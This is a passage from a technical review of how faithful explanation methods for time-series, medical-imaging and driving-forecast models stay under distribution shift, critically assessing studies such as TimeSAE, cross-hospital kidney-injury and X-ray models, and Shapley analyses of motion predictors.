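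Ozechi concludes that faithfulness declines as the data drift, but results from separate detectors that Ozechi trained on each later period suggest another cause. The detector trained on the last period scored 3.06% on the first period and 2.89% on the last. If distance from the training data had caused the decline, this detector should have done best on its own period. The test probably just has less effect on the later transactions, perhaps because their values lie closer to the medians it inserts. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs a model trained on the new data as a control.

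Ozechi's results on replacing the model are clearer. When tested on retrained detectors, the original detector's explanations had 72% to 77% of the effect of the retrained detectors' own explanations. This was about 14 to 16 times the effect of randomly chosen inputs, and the ratio did not fall over the four periods.

### Measuring how far the data moved

To interpret a change in explanation quality, researchers also need to know how large the shift was. One common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probability of each possible value in two populations:

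$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

If 20% of patients at the old hospital had high lactate and 40% do at the new one, the divergence of the new population from the old is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8), or about 0.10. It would be 0 if the two populations were identical, and infinite if the new hospital had a kind of patient that the old one never had.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) works with similarities between pairs of records. A function $k$, called a kernel, gives a value near 1 for similar records and near 0 for very different ones. If $x$ and $x'$ are drawn from the old data and $y$ and $y'$ from the new,

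$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

If the populations are the same, old and new records are on average as similar to each other as records within each population are, and the MMD is 0. In the earlier example of two blood-pressure sensors, the old readings are (0, 0) or (1, 1) equally often, and the readings after a fault are (0, 1) or (1, 0) equally often. Each sensor still reads 0 half the time, so checking one variable at a time would miss the change. With the kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2), the average similarity is 0.684 between records from the same population and 0.607 between records from different populations, so the MMD is 0.39. The result depends on how quickly the kernel falls with distance, so values from different studies are rarely comparable.

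Kernel density estimation can score a single record. It places a small bump of probability on every training record and adds the bumps up:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_h(x - x_i)$$

where $h$ sets the width of the bumps. Researchers usually report the logarithm of this density, and a low value means that few training records lie nearby. In a table of 816 cells almost every patient is far from every other, so the estimate becomes less reliable as series get longer.

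None of these measures tests faithfulness. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* uses all three to check whether the series that explainers generate stay close to the data. This check concerns off-support queries, not new hospitals. A distance can still suggest where an explainer will be less faithful. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* reports that, in the language models it examines, text from a later period moved the activations less than text from another domain and produced a smaller faithfulness gap. The two quantities are partly related by construction, though, because both are computed from the same matrix of activations.

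### How TimeSAE learns its explanations

Oublal and colleagues designed TimeSAE specifically for explanations outside the training support. As a sparse autoencoder of the input series, it needs no access to the predictor's internal activations. Training combines four requirements:

1. An encoder $\mathcal{E}$ turns the series $x$ into a list of concept strengths $c$, and a decoder $g$ rebuilds the series from them. Each concept has its own learned threshold, below which its strength becomes zero, and a penalty on the number of active concepts keeps most of them off. A series of 96 steps and 7 variables, at 1.7 concepts per cell, gets about 1,140 concepts.
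2. The predictor $f$ should give the same output for the rebuilt series as for the original. This requirement, called label fidelity, adds the penalty $\|f(x) - f(g(\mathcal{E}(x)))\|^2$. Without it, the autoencoder could reproduce the general shape of a patient's blood pressure and lose the brief dip that set off the alarm.
3. A counterfactual loss gives each concept a recognisable effect. TimeSAE changes one concept, decodes the result and runs $f$ on it. The loss rewards similar outputs when the same change is made in two different series, and different outputs when the changes differ.
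4. A consistency loss prepares the encoder for unfamiliar series. TimeSAE combines concepts from the training data in a new way, decodes this combination $c'$ into a series and encodes it again. The penalty $\|\mathcal{E}(g(c')) - c'\|^2$ is small if the encoder recovers the concepts that went in.

Suppose some training patients had a racing pulse and others a falling temperature, but none had both. The consistency loss would train the encoder to recognise the two patterns together, but it can't add a pattern that no training patient had. It also doesn't involve $f$, so it makes the encoder and decoder consistent with each other on unfamiliar series without measuring how the predictor responds to them.

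The counterfactual loss rewards similar effects in different patients, so it could also hide cases where the effects differ. For example, falling blood pressure may have a large effect on the prediction when albumin is low and a small one when albumin is normal.

Oublal and colleagues prove that TimeSAE ranks concepts by their true effects if its errors in estimating those effects are small enough. For example, if changing one concept truly raises a forecast by 0.30 and changing another raises it by 0.10, the estimates keep the right order as long as each is off by less than 0.10. They acknowledge that the true effects are unavailable after a shift, so nobody can check this condition then. Yet they report correlations of 0.79 to 0.83 between true and estimated effects under shift, so it is unclear what those correlations compare.

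### TimeSAE under five shifts

Oublal and colleagues trained the explainers on one dataset and tested them on another. The ETT data include hourly series from two counties, ETTh1 and ETTh2, and a series with finer time resolution, ETTm1. The other tests transferred the explainers from weather to energy data, between two collections of body-sensor recordings, and from data on elite long jumpers to data on intermediate ones.

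They scored the explanations by AUPRC against a set of correct answers, and by a removal score, the squared change in the predictor's output after removing the parts that the explainer called relevant. Higher is better for both:

| Test | AUPRC: TimeSAE | TimeX++ | Integrated gradients | Removal: TimeSAE | TimeX++ | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, no shift | 0.741 | 0.719 | 0.418 | 2.12 | 1.78 | 1.36 |
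| ETTh1 to ETTh2 | 0.641 | 0.628 | 0.388 | 2.09 | 1.73 | 1.28 |
| ETTh1 to ETTm1 | 0.619 | 0.601 | 0.371 | 2.01 | 1.86 | 1.24 |
| Weather to ETTh1 | 0.598 | 0.583 | 0.352 | 1.95 | 1.81 | 1.19 |
| Between activity datasets | 0.612 | 0.602 | 0.361 | 1.98 | 1.84 | 1.22 |
| Elite to intermediate jumpers | 0.671 | 0.659 | 0.411 | 2.05 | 1.93 | 1.31 |

TimeSAE has the highest score in every row, but under shift its AUPRC lead over TimeX++ is at most 0.018, while the standard deviations across runs are between 0.03 and 0.04.

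Oublal and colleagues also say that TimeSAE degrades markedly less than the other explainers, but this holds for only one measure on one of the two shifts that can be tested. Both shifts start from ETTh1, the only dataset for which the table gives unshifted scores. From ETTh1 to ETTh2, AUPRC fell most for TimeSAE (13.5%, compared with 12.7% for TimeX++ and 7.2% for integrated gradients), while the removal score fell least for TimeSAE (1.4%, compared with 2.8% and 5.9%). From ETTh1 to ETTm1, TimeSAE again had the largest fall in AUPRC, and its removal score fell by 5.2% while that of TimeX++ rose by 4.5%.

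The AUPRC figures are hard to interpret. For heartbeats, the correct explanation is the QRS complex. For energy data, Oublal and colleagues give only a general rule, that an input is correct if it causes the predicted label to change. But a forecast of oil temperature has no label, and they don't specify how to alter each reading or how much the forecast must change for the reading to count. A fall in AUPRC could therefore mean that the explanations got worse or that the reference answers changed.

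The removal score avoids this problem, but part of it may come from imperfect rebuilding, because it compares $f$'s output for the original series with its output for a rebuilt series that lacks some concepts. Mishra's experiments on Chronos probably had the same flaw. A shift makes rebuilding harder, which could raise the score even as the explanations get worse. The reported rebuilding errors are small, but they could still matter because the fall from 2.12 to 2.09 is also small.

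Some of the reported numbers also conflict. A second table for the same shift from ETTh1 to ETTh2 lists an unshifted AUPRC of 0.416 instead of 0.702 for TimeX, the predecessor of TimeX++. In that table, TimeX lost 3.6% under the shift, less than any explainer in the main table.

Oublal and colleagues call the consistency loss the main reason for TimeSAE's robustness. When they left it out on FreqShapes, an artificial dataset, the removal score fell by 24.1%, but that experiment involved no shift. The complete method's scores on FreqShapes, 0.741 and 2.12, are also identical to those for ETTh1, which may be a coincidence or a mix-up. Training TimeSAE on ETTh1 with and without the consistency loss, then testing both versions on ETTh2, would show how much the loss contributes to robustness under shift.

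### Kidney-injury models at six health systems

Hospital data show more directly what goes wrong when a model is used in a new health system. In *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained a model on data from one American health system and tested it on five others. The model predicts moderate-to-severe kidney injury within 48 hours from daily summaries of each patient's record. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees, not a deep network.

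The model had an AUC of 0.81 on later patients from its own health system and 0.68 to 0.80 at other sites. Song and colleagues then refitted the model at each site, which generally improved it, and compared which variables mattered. Creatinine, age, height, body mass index, haemoglobin and a clotting test were important at every site, while many drugs and other laboratory tests were important at only one or two.

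In this comparison of six different models, the best predictors differed between sites, and some of the differences came from record-keeping. The original model's second most important variable was a particular code for injectable vancomycin, an antibiotic that can harm the kidneys. The other sites all recorded the same drug under different codes. Because each site's explanations describe a different model, they could all be accurate for their own models, and the comparison doesn't show whether one model's explanations stay faithful at a new hospital.

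The original model would therefore process a patient who received vancomycin at a new site as if the drug had not been given. A faithful attribution map would not show the drug raising the predicted risk. The map would describe the model accurately, and a clinician who knew about the drug could see from it that something was missing.

Haemoglobin was associated with kidney injury in opposite directions at two of the sites. Song and colleagues traced this to systematically higher recorded values among the sicker patients at one of these sites. Someone who saw only the feature importance would have missed the reversal, because haemoglobin ranked high at both.

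Song and colleagues also used the explanations to predict how much accuracy a move would cost. They calculated an adjusted MMD between the old and new sites using only the variables that the original model found most important. With the top 13 variables, this distance had a correlation of 0.95 with the loss of AUC, and the fitted line was

$$\text{loss of AUC} = -0.018 + 0.344 \times \text{adjusted MMD}$$

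A site at a distance of 0.3 would be expected to lose about 0.085. The method needs no outcomes from the new hospital, so it is attractive as an early check. But the line is based on five target sites, and the researchers chose 13 because that number gave the best correlation. They repeated the analysis using every site as the starting point and three types of model, and 16 of the 18 combinations reached a correlation above 0.9. The average slope across these was 0.257, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.44. The distance therefore predicts which hospitals will lose more accuracy better than it predicts how much they will lose.

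### Chest X-rays at new hospitals

A large test with fixed networks used images rather than time series. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then applied both, unchanged, to X-rays from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, such as an enlarged heart.

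They summarised each attribution map by its enrichment, the share of the attribution that falls on the chest divided by the share of the picture the chest occupies. A map spread evenly over the picture scores 1. Enrichment measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because a network can depend on something outside the chest, and a faithful map should then show it.

The maps changed between hospitals. DenseNet-121's maps were less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and for four of ten in Hanoi. Pooling the findings hid these changes because each hospital had a different mix of conditions. For the vision transformer, enrichment rose at Stanford, but in Hanoi it fell for four findings and rose for two.

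The direction of the change in the maps did not follow the networks' performance. On the findings each site shared with the NIH, DenseNet-121's average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. Its maps became less concentrated for some findings at both sites, so an engineer who saw only the maps could not have told at which hospital the network performed better.

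Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether implausible maps could be used to identify individual mistakes. The following figures are AUCs for separating DenseNet-121's correct positive findings from its false alarms, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Confidence is the distance between the network's score and its decision threshold.

| Hospital | Enrichment of the map | Network's confidence |
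|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Adding enrichment to an error detector based on confidence improved it by at most 0.011, even at the upper end of the confidence intervals. In Hanoi, it made the detector for DenseNet-121 worse by 0.023. At the NIH, more concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors after adjusting for confidence, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, more concentrated maps were associated with fewer errors. Much of this reversal probably came from the mix of findings at each hospital, since enrichment was close to uninformative within single findings at both.

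The way such maps work partly explains this result. For DenseNet-121, the values of the full class map add up to the network's score, apart from a constant. The map therefore shows only how the evidence behind the score is distributed over the image, and in a confident false alarm, much of that evidence lies in the chest. Integrated gradients on a patient's record have a similar property, called completeness, so only the distribution of attributions over readings and hours could add information about errors.

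The results still may not apply to hospital time series. Chapagai and colleagues tested only one summary of the maps, and a chest region has no exact counterpart in a table of measurements. But the study used far more data than most tests of explanations under shift, and it compared the maps with the model's confidence, which requires no extra computation.

### Which change in the data lowered accuracy

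*Going Beyond Static* (Liu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) introduced Time-Series Shift Attribution to identify which difference in the data is responsible when a model does worse in a new population. Unlike an attribution map, it explains a fall in performance rather than a prediction.

The method first describes each series by 17 properties, such as its average, trend, dominant frequency, short-term variability and number of abrupt changes. It also adds fixed features such as age. It then checks whether a model can predict the network's errors from these descriptions. If the model can't, the descriptions leave out something important.

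To score a property $S$, the method compares patients from the old population $P$ and the new population $Q$ who are alike in everything else:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_Q(\tilde X_{-S}) - R_P(\tilde X_{-S})\big]$$

Here $\tilde X_{-S}$ contains all the properties except $S$, and $R_P$ and $R_Q$ are the network's expected errors in the two populations for patients with those properties. If patients who match on everything except age have an error rate of 10% in the old population and 18% in the new one, age gets a score of 8 percentage points.

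Some of those 8 points may not be due to age, because the comparison also includes the effect of any unrecorded differences in how the new hospital treats patients. Matching patients on every property, including age, gives an estimate of this unexplained part, and the age score should be compared with it. The scores for different properties do not necessarily add up to the total fall.

The estimate combines models of the network's error with a model of which population a patient came from, and it is consistent if either part is correct. Both parts need patients who could plausibly belong to either population, and an adult hospital and a children's hospital would have too few of them. The method also needs outcomes from the new population, so it can diagnose a fall in performance but can't give early warning of one.

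Liu and colleagues tested the method with transformers on MIMIC intensive-care records. In one test, they created a known age shift by training on patients with an average age of 57 and testing on patients with an average age of 77. Accuracy in predicting death fell from 87.7% to 73.8%. The method correctly ranked age first, and reweighting the training data by age improved the model.

In another test, Liu and colleagues trained a network to predict ventilator use from the first day of a stay and applied it to new patients on their second day. Accuracy fell from 93.7% to 81.3%, and the ten highest-ranked causes were all properties of the measurements over time. They checked this more directly than most explanation studies do, by testing the network on new patients on their first day. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points, so nearly all of the loss came from the change of day rather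 than the change of patients.

*ShapShift* (2026) offers a related analysis that doesn't require outcomes. Using census data, it traces a change in a model's average prediction to changes in the make-up of the population. For neural networks it works through a surrogate model, so its accuracy depends on how closely the surrogate matches the network. It also can't show whether a higher average predicted risk is an error or an accurate response to sicker patients.

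### Changed explanations as an alarm

The alarm that Mougan and colleagues built from Shapley values does not require outcome data. They proved that whenever the distribution of predictions changes, the distribution of Shapley values changes too. The Shapley values can also change when the predictions do not. For example, suppose a model adds one point for a fast pulse and one for low blood pressure. If every earlier patient had only a fast pulse and every later patient has only low blood pressure, every prediction is still 1, but the explanations change.

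That extra sensitivity is useful when the reason for a prediction matters. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) reports that tracking changes in explanations detected input shifts better than the best competing methods. The same input shift affected the explanations differently depending on what the model predicted.

An alarm of this kind misses pure concept shift and can also miss a drop in performance that is measurable from outcomes. In Ozechi's data, the ranking of inputs stayed similar between periods, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.83, but the fixed fraud detector's area under the precision-recall curve fell by 46%, far more than the slightly lower rate of fraud could explain. An alarm trained on the full attributions might have detected more than a comparison of rankings, but Ozechi did not test one.

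Retraining a network can cause false alarms, because its attribution maps can change even when the data has not shifted. *Signal or noise?* compares maps from networks trained on the same electrocardiograms for the same task, with different random seeds. All the networks performed well, but their maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. Even for recognising a normal heart rhythm, where few parts of the signal should matter, it was 0.57. If a hospital retrained its network and found a correlation of 0.5 between the old and new maps, that would not be evidence of a shift. Keeping the network fixed removes this source of variation, but attributions still vary from month to month as the patients change, so staff would need to measure that ordinary variation before setting a threshold for an alarm.

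Simpler alarms may work just as well. In another test on MIMIC records, Liu and colleagues fitted a decision tree to the properties of each series and to fixed features such as age, to find the kinds of patient for whom a mortality network made the most errors. On new patients, the network was wrong 52.0% of the time in the region marked as risky and 3.7% in the region marked as safe. The test and training patients came from the same hospital, so this doesn't show that the regions would hold elsewhere. Still, an alarm based on explanations should have to beat this result.

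The evidence supports using changes in explanations to decide where to look for a problem, but not to decide whether a given prediction is wrong. In Song and colleagues' study, the original hospital had 38,920 variables, and only 1,933 of them existed at all six sites, so a monitor that reported every missing column would make the missing vancomycin code hard to spot. A monitor of attributions would show that this code, one of the model's strongest predictors, had stopped contributing to any patient's predicted risk. An engineer could then find the coding mismatch within the first weeks, but would still need outcomes to learn how many patients had received the wrong risk score.

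## Which inputs motion predictors for driving use

Within seconds of a forecast, a car's sensors record where the surrounding traffic went, while a hospital may wait days to learn whether a risk score was right. Researchers who study motion predictors have therefore mostly asked which inputs make a forecast more accurate rather than which inputs it depends on, and the answers can differ.

### Forecasts and their errors

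A motion predictor receives the recent track of the road user whose path it forecasts (the target), the tracks of the target's neighbours and usually a map with lanes and traffic lights. In the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded street scenes, the input tracks cover 1.1 seconds and the forecast covers the next 8 seconds. The predictor returns $K$ possible future tracks, often six, usually with a probability for each.

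The usual measure of accuracy is displacement error, the distance between the predicted and the true position. Researchers average it over the forecast and keep the best of the $K$ tracks:

$$\mathrm{minADE}_K = \min_{k \le K}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|\hat y^{(k)}_t - y_t\big\|$$

Here $y_t$ is the true position at step $t$ and $\hat y^{(k)}_t$ is the predicted position in track $k$. Suppose a car turns right, and one predicted track also turns right but is off by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres at three successive steps. Its average displacement error is 1 metre, and its final displacement error is 1.5 metres. If the other tracks all go straight and end up further from the car's true position, the minADE is also 1 metre.

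The miss rate is the share of cases in which no predicted track ends within a set distance of the true end point. With a limit of 2 metres, this forecast would not be a miss. Neither measure would change if the predictor had given the right turn a probability of only 1%. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) would be higher, because it rises when a forecast gives less probability to what happened.

### Whole road users as units

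Importance scores for single coordinates make little sense in traffic, because hiding part of a track makes a road user appear to jump. Removing the whole road user leaves an emptier street, which is usually a realistic scene. Scoring whole road users also reduces the number of scores, from 528 to 24 for 24 neighbours with 11 past two-dimensional positions each.

The choice of units may also affect the scores more than the choice of replacement values does. *MotionBench-XAI* (Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane, 2026) found this for Shapley values on artificial data and on recordings of human gait, heartbeats and sound, though not on driving data.

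Removing whole road users can still produce odd scenes. If a van has stopped for a pedestrian, removing only the pedestrian leaves the van stopped for no visible reason.

### The target's own past

In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) adapted Shapley values to trajectory prediction. They divided a network's accuracy, rather than its forecast, among the target's past and its neighbours. They removed a neighbour by cutting its link to the target inside the network, and removed the target's past by replacing it with the track of someone standing still. Since neighbours differ from scene to scene, they took the highest neighbour score in each scene and averaged these across scenes.

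The study applied its method to networks that were among the best at the time, using pedestrian recordings, drone footage of a university campus and nuScenes, a set of drives in Boston and Singapore. The target's own past contributed most to the predictions, while even the most helpful neighbour contributed almost nothing. The study then added a random road user from another scene or time. This road user scored about as high as the real neighbours, so the networks had not learned to distinguish real neighbours from random ones.

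When Makansi and colleagues removed all the neighbours in the basketball data, Trajectron++'s minADE rose from 4.86 to 6.62. On the other datasets, the networks' minADE changed by at most 0.01. Real basketball players also had much higher contribution scores than random ones. In one counterattack, three players and the ball contributed more to the prediction than the target's own past. These networks can therefore learn interactions when the training data contain enough of them.

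How much the past appears to contribute depends partly on the baseline that replaces it. Replacing the history of a car moving at 15 metres per second with that of a parked car will ruin almost any forecast. Comparing real and random neighbours avoids this problem.

A score based on accuracy can also miss an input that the forecast depends on. Suppose a network places a car 1 metre too far left when a cyclist is absent and 1 metre too far right when the cyclist is present. The cyclist moves the forecast by 2 metres, but the error is 1 metre either way, so the cyclist scores zero. Makansi and colleagues showed that neighbours did not improve the forecasts, which is weaker than showing that the forecasts did not depend on them.

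### Removing irrelevant road users

Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, measured that dependence using human labels. Five people watched each 20-second scene in the Waymo validation data and marked every road user that influenced the self-driving car in any way. A road user counted as relevant if even one person marked it. By this generous standard, only 13% of road users were relevant. Those road users were on average 28 metres from the car, compared with 49 metres for all road users.

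The researchers then removed everyone else and ran the predictors again. The car's true path stayed the same, so a good forecast should have stayed much the same too. Because errors rose in some scenes and fell in others, they averaged the size of the change in each scene, regardless of its direction:

| Network | Original minADE (m) | minADE after removal (m) | Average change per scene (m) | Change relative to original |
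|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 | 37.5% |
| Scene Transformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 | 25.7% |

The average error rose by only 3% to 6%, which would have hidden most of the effect. The error changed little in most scenes, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, and by up to 8 metres. In one example, the predictor's output no longer included the right turn that the car went on to make.

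The networks were more sensitive to relevant road users, however. Removing them changed the error by 0.145 metres on average, compared with 0.051 metres for removing an equal number of irrelevant ones. Much of the effect in the table therefore comes from removing so many road users at once, which can leave a street emptier than almost any in the training data. Roelofs and colleagues suggest this kind of distribution shift as one possible cause.

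They also suggest that the networks overfit to coincidences, such as the number of cars in a distant car park, or infer the road's position from other vehicles. In some scenes, the forecast broke traffic rules once the other vehicles were removed, even though the map was still available. A network that locates the edge of the road from parked cars could fail where nobody parks on the street.

The labels describe what mattered to a driver, not what a network should use. In a queue of cars, the labellers had to mark only the one directly in front. If the first car in the queue brakes, a good predictor might use that to forecast that the others will slow down. Removing the first car would then change the forecast, even though the car was labelled irrelevant.

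Changes to training can reduce this sensitivity. When Roelofs and colleagues randomly dropped stationary road users while training one version of MultiPath++, the average change fell from 0.226 to 0.183 metres, and the ordinary error also fell. More training data also helped. Navarro and colleagues have since used the labels in their benchmark for distribution shift. They hold out the 15% of scenes with the most irrelevant road users, remove those road users and test on the edited scenes. A higher error there could arise because the model relies on irrelevant road users or because the edited scenes are unusually empty.

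### Neighbours that make forecasts worse

In *Super Agents and Confounders* (April 2026), Jost, Paparusso and colleagues scored neighbours one by one in five newer predictors. They trained QEANet and LAformer on nuScenes, and MTR and EDA on a fifth of the Waymo data, using five random seeds for each model. They also trained BeTop, which forecasts two interacting road users together, on all the Waymo data with three seeds.

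Like Makansi and colleagues, they used Shapley values for accuracy, here measured by NLL, and estimated them from a sample of the possible orders. They call a neighbour that lowers the error a "Super Agent" and one that raises it a "Confounding Agent". They then ran an insertion test, the reverse of a deletion test. They started with only the target in the scene, added neighbours from most to least helpful, and recorded the error.

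The resulting curve is U-shaped. The error falls as the few helpful neighbours enter, stays level for a while and rises again as the harmful ones follow. In QEANet, the rise was much larger on validation scenes than on training scenes, which suggests that the network had memorised irrelevant details of its training traffic. The ends and the low point of the curve can be compared across all five predictors by their average displacement error in metres:

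| Predictor | No neighbours | Only helpful neighbours | All neighbours | Share of the benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet (nuScenes) | 1.116 | 0.961 | 1.053 | 59% |
| LAformer (nuScenes) | 1.024 | 0.882 | 0.948 | 46% |
| MTR (Waymo) | 0.893 | 0.695 | 0.700 | 3% |
| EDA (Waymo) | 0.841 | 0.667 | 0.673 | 3% |
| BeTop (Waymo, joint forecasts) | 1.221 | 0.912 | 0.988 | 25% |

The last column is the rise from the second error to the third, divided by the fall from the first to the second. Jost and colleagues conclude that the good and bad effects of neighbours nearly cancel out. That is a fair description of QEANet, but in MTR and EDA the harmful neighbours add almost no error by this measure.

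All five predictors did worse without neighbours, unlike the older networks that Makansi and colleagues tested. But the figures for empty scenes may exaggerate how much neighbours help, because the predictors were trained on scenes with traffic. When Jost and colleagues removed all the neighbours, MTR's error varied about three times as much between seeds, as expected for inputs outside the training support. Training a separate network without neighbours would give a fairer comparison.

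The low point of the curve is also too optimistic, because the true future is used to decide which neighbours count as helpful. If every neighbour nudged the forecast slightly in a random direction, some would happen to push it towards the true path. Keeping only those would lower the error and produce a U-shaped curve, even though none of the neighbours carried any information.

### Agreement between retrained networks

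To find out whether the labels "helpful" and "harmful" were stable, Jost and colleagues first ran the same QEANet network five times with different random numbers at prediction time. Most neighbours were consistently helpful or consistently harmful. They then compared five networks that differed only in their training seed. For each neighbour $i$, they calculated the share of the $N$ networks in which it lowered the error:

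$$r_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\phi_{i,j} < 0\big)$$

Here $\phi_{i,j}$ is the neighbour's Shapley value in network $j$, and a negative value means the neighbour lowers the error. If a coin toss decided each value's sign, all five networks would agree on about 6% of neighbours. The observed agreement was close to this.

Jost and colleagues infer that each training run produces a different way of making decisions. They may be right, but the same result could arise if all the networks used a neighbour in the same way. Suppose that without a parked van in the input, one network's forecast is 1 metre too far left and another's is 1 metre too far right, and that including the van shifts both forecasts half a metre to the left. The van then increases the first network's error and reduces the second's. Comparing how each neighbour moves the forecast, instead of how it changes the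 error, would distinguish between these explanations.

The comparison with human labels has a similar weakness. MTR and EDA depend more on the road users that people marked as relevant than on the irrelevant ones, even if that dependence does not always improve the forecast. Removing the relevant road users changed MTR's error by 61.7% on average, against 12.7% for the irrelevant ones. For EDA the figures were 72.7% and 17.0%. Jost and colleagues conclude that MTR does not prioritise the relevant road users, but they base this on how often each group lowered the error. The relevant ones were only slightly more likely than chance to do so, and the irrelevant ones were no more likely than chance.

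A network is a poor candidate for use in a new city if reacting to neighbours improves its predictions in one scene and worsens them in the next. In QEANet, the harm was larger on unseen scenes than on training scenes, even though both came from the same collection of drives. Jost and colleagues did not test the networks on a city missing from the training data, where traffic might differ more.

### The conditional information bottleneck

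Jost and colleagues also tried to make predictors ignore unhelpful neighbours. They inserted a conditional information bottleneck, a module that compresses what the network knows about the neighbours, taking the target's own track into account. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\, I(A;\,Z \mid P) - I(F;\,Z \mid P)$$

where $A$ describes the neighbours, $P$ the target's past and $F$ the target's future, and $Z$ is the compressed version of $A$. The symbol $I$ stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term charges a price, $\beta$, for every bit about the neighbours that the module lets through. The second rewards information that helps to predict the future.

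Suppose the target is equally likely to stop or drive on, and a pedestrian's track would reveal which. The track then provides one bit of information about the target's future. If describing the track takes two bits, keeping it changes the loss by $2\beta - 1$, which lowers the loss only if $\beta$ is below 0.5. If the target is already braking hard, its own past shows that it will stop, so the pedestrian's track adds no information and the module should drop it. The method needs no labels of relevant road users, but developers have to find a suitable $\beta$ by trial and error.

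The bottleneck's gains were small and depended on the predictor. It lowered average displacement error by 1.0% in QEANet, 1.3% in MTR and 2.1% in EDA, but raised it by 3.9% in LAformer and 3.0% in BeTop. QEANet improved by a similar amount in scenes with no neighbours, so its gain did not come from using neighbours better.

Sensitivity to disturbances fell more consistently. Removing irrelevant road users changed EDA's error by 14.8%, down from 17.0%, and MTR's by 11.6%, down from 12.7%. In LAformer, the effect of noise in the input tracks fell by about two thirds. However, LAformer also gained less accuracy from its neighbours than before, so it may have become steadier just by using them less. MTR and EDA also reacted less to the removal of relevant road users, which is not obviously an improvement.

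The bottleneck strengthened the benefit from road users that already helped in all five versions of MTR. It did not make the same neighbours helpful across retrained networks, or increase the share of relevant road users that lowered the error.

### From one road to another

In *Generalizability Analysis of Graph-based Trajectory Predictor with Vectorized Representation*, Lu, Zhan and colleagues (2022) compared attributions for driving models trained in different places. They trained a separate version of VectorNet, a network that represents tracks and lane markings as short line segments, at each of six sites and tested each version at all six. The sites were in China, the United States and Germany, and included expressway merges, roundabouts and intersections. The network used one second of history to predict the next three.

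A version trained on a Chinese expressway missed 9.6% of cases at its own site and 89.4% at an American intersection. A version trained on an American roundabout did better at the same intersection. Lu and colleagues used integrated gradients to divide the credit for each version's accuracy there:

| Training site | Target's own track | Other road users | Map | Miss rate at the intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
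| Chinese expressway | 68% | 28% | 4% | 89.4% |
| American roundabout | 58% | 26% | 16% | 52.8% |

A network trained on an expressway would plausibly learn to extend the target's track and follow the traffic, since it has little need for a map. The map matters much more at an intersection. But the comparison covers only two networks, and the roundabout provided more than twice as many training examples. The amount of data can matter more than the location. The roundabout network had a slightly lower miss rate at a German roundabout than the network trained there (42.8% against 45.5%), which had about a ninth as many training examples.

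Individual attribution maps were less reliable signs of trouble. In one failure at an intersection, the expressway version gave high scores to stop lines and other markings absent from its training data, but did not use them to find the right path. That map would have looked plausible to an engineer. In another failure, a network relied almost entirely on the target's own track and missed a left turn inside a roundabout. But in a successful forecast, much of the attribution also went to a single line, the border of the roundabout.

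Lu and colleagues did not test whether the maps were equally faithful at familiar and unfamiliar sites. Their baseline adds random noise to positions and speeds, so the path from the baseline to the real input passes through tracks that no car could drive. A network's gradients on those tracks may depend on the site where it was trained.

### Features inside driving models

Attribution to road users can't show what information a network encodes about them. In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) looked for readable features in the activations of three motion transformers. Linear classifiers could recover a road user's speed, acceleration, direction and type from these activations with high accuracy. To test whether the forecasts depended on these features, they calculated the direction in activation space from slow to fast road users and added multiples of it to the activations while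 the network was running. The predicted speed changed almost in proportion to the amount added.

Taş and Wagner used this control to correct an artificial concept shift, which they created by slowing the true future tracks in the Waymo data by about half without changing the histories. The RedMotion network had a minADE of 3.27 metres on these data. A correction of the right size reduced it to 1.17 metres, and corrections that were too weak or too strong still brought it below 1.9 metres. Taş and Wagner knew how large the shift was, but in a new city engineers would first have to measure it from recorded traffic.

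The directions for speed, acceleration and the change from pedestrian to vehicle also lay within 12 degrees of each other, so raising the "speed" of a pedestrian also makes the representation passed to later layers more like a vehicle's. The control worked better for a network trained on Waymo data than for one trained on Argoverse 2. With tracks of the same length, a linear fit explained 97% of the variation in predicted speed changes for the Waymo network, but only 28% for the Argoverse 2 network.

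Two studies from 2026 apply sparse autoencoders to planners, which choose the car's own path from camera images. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) examines GTRS, a planner that scores each possible path separately for collisions, traffic lights and other criteria. Features that respond to a car ahead affected all of these scores, including the one for obeying traffic lights. In the training data, a car stopped close ahead often coincides with a red light. This association could mislead the planner where cars often stop for other reasons, such as deliveries.

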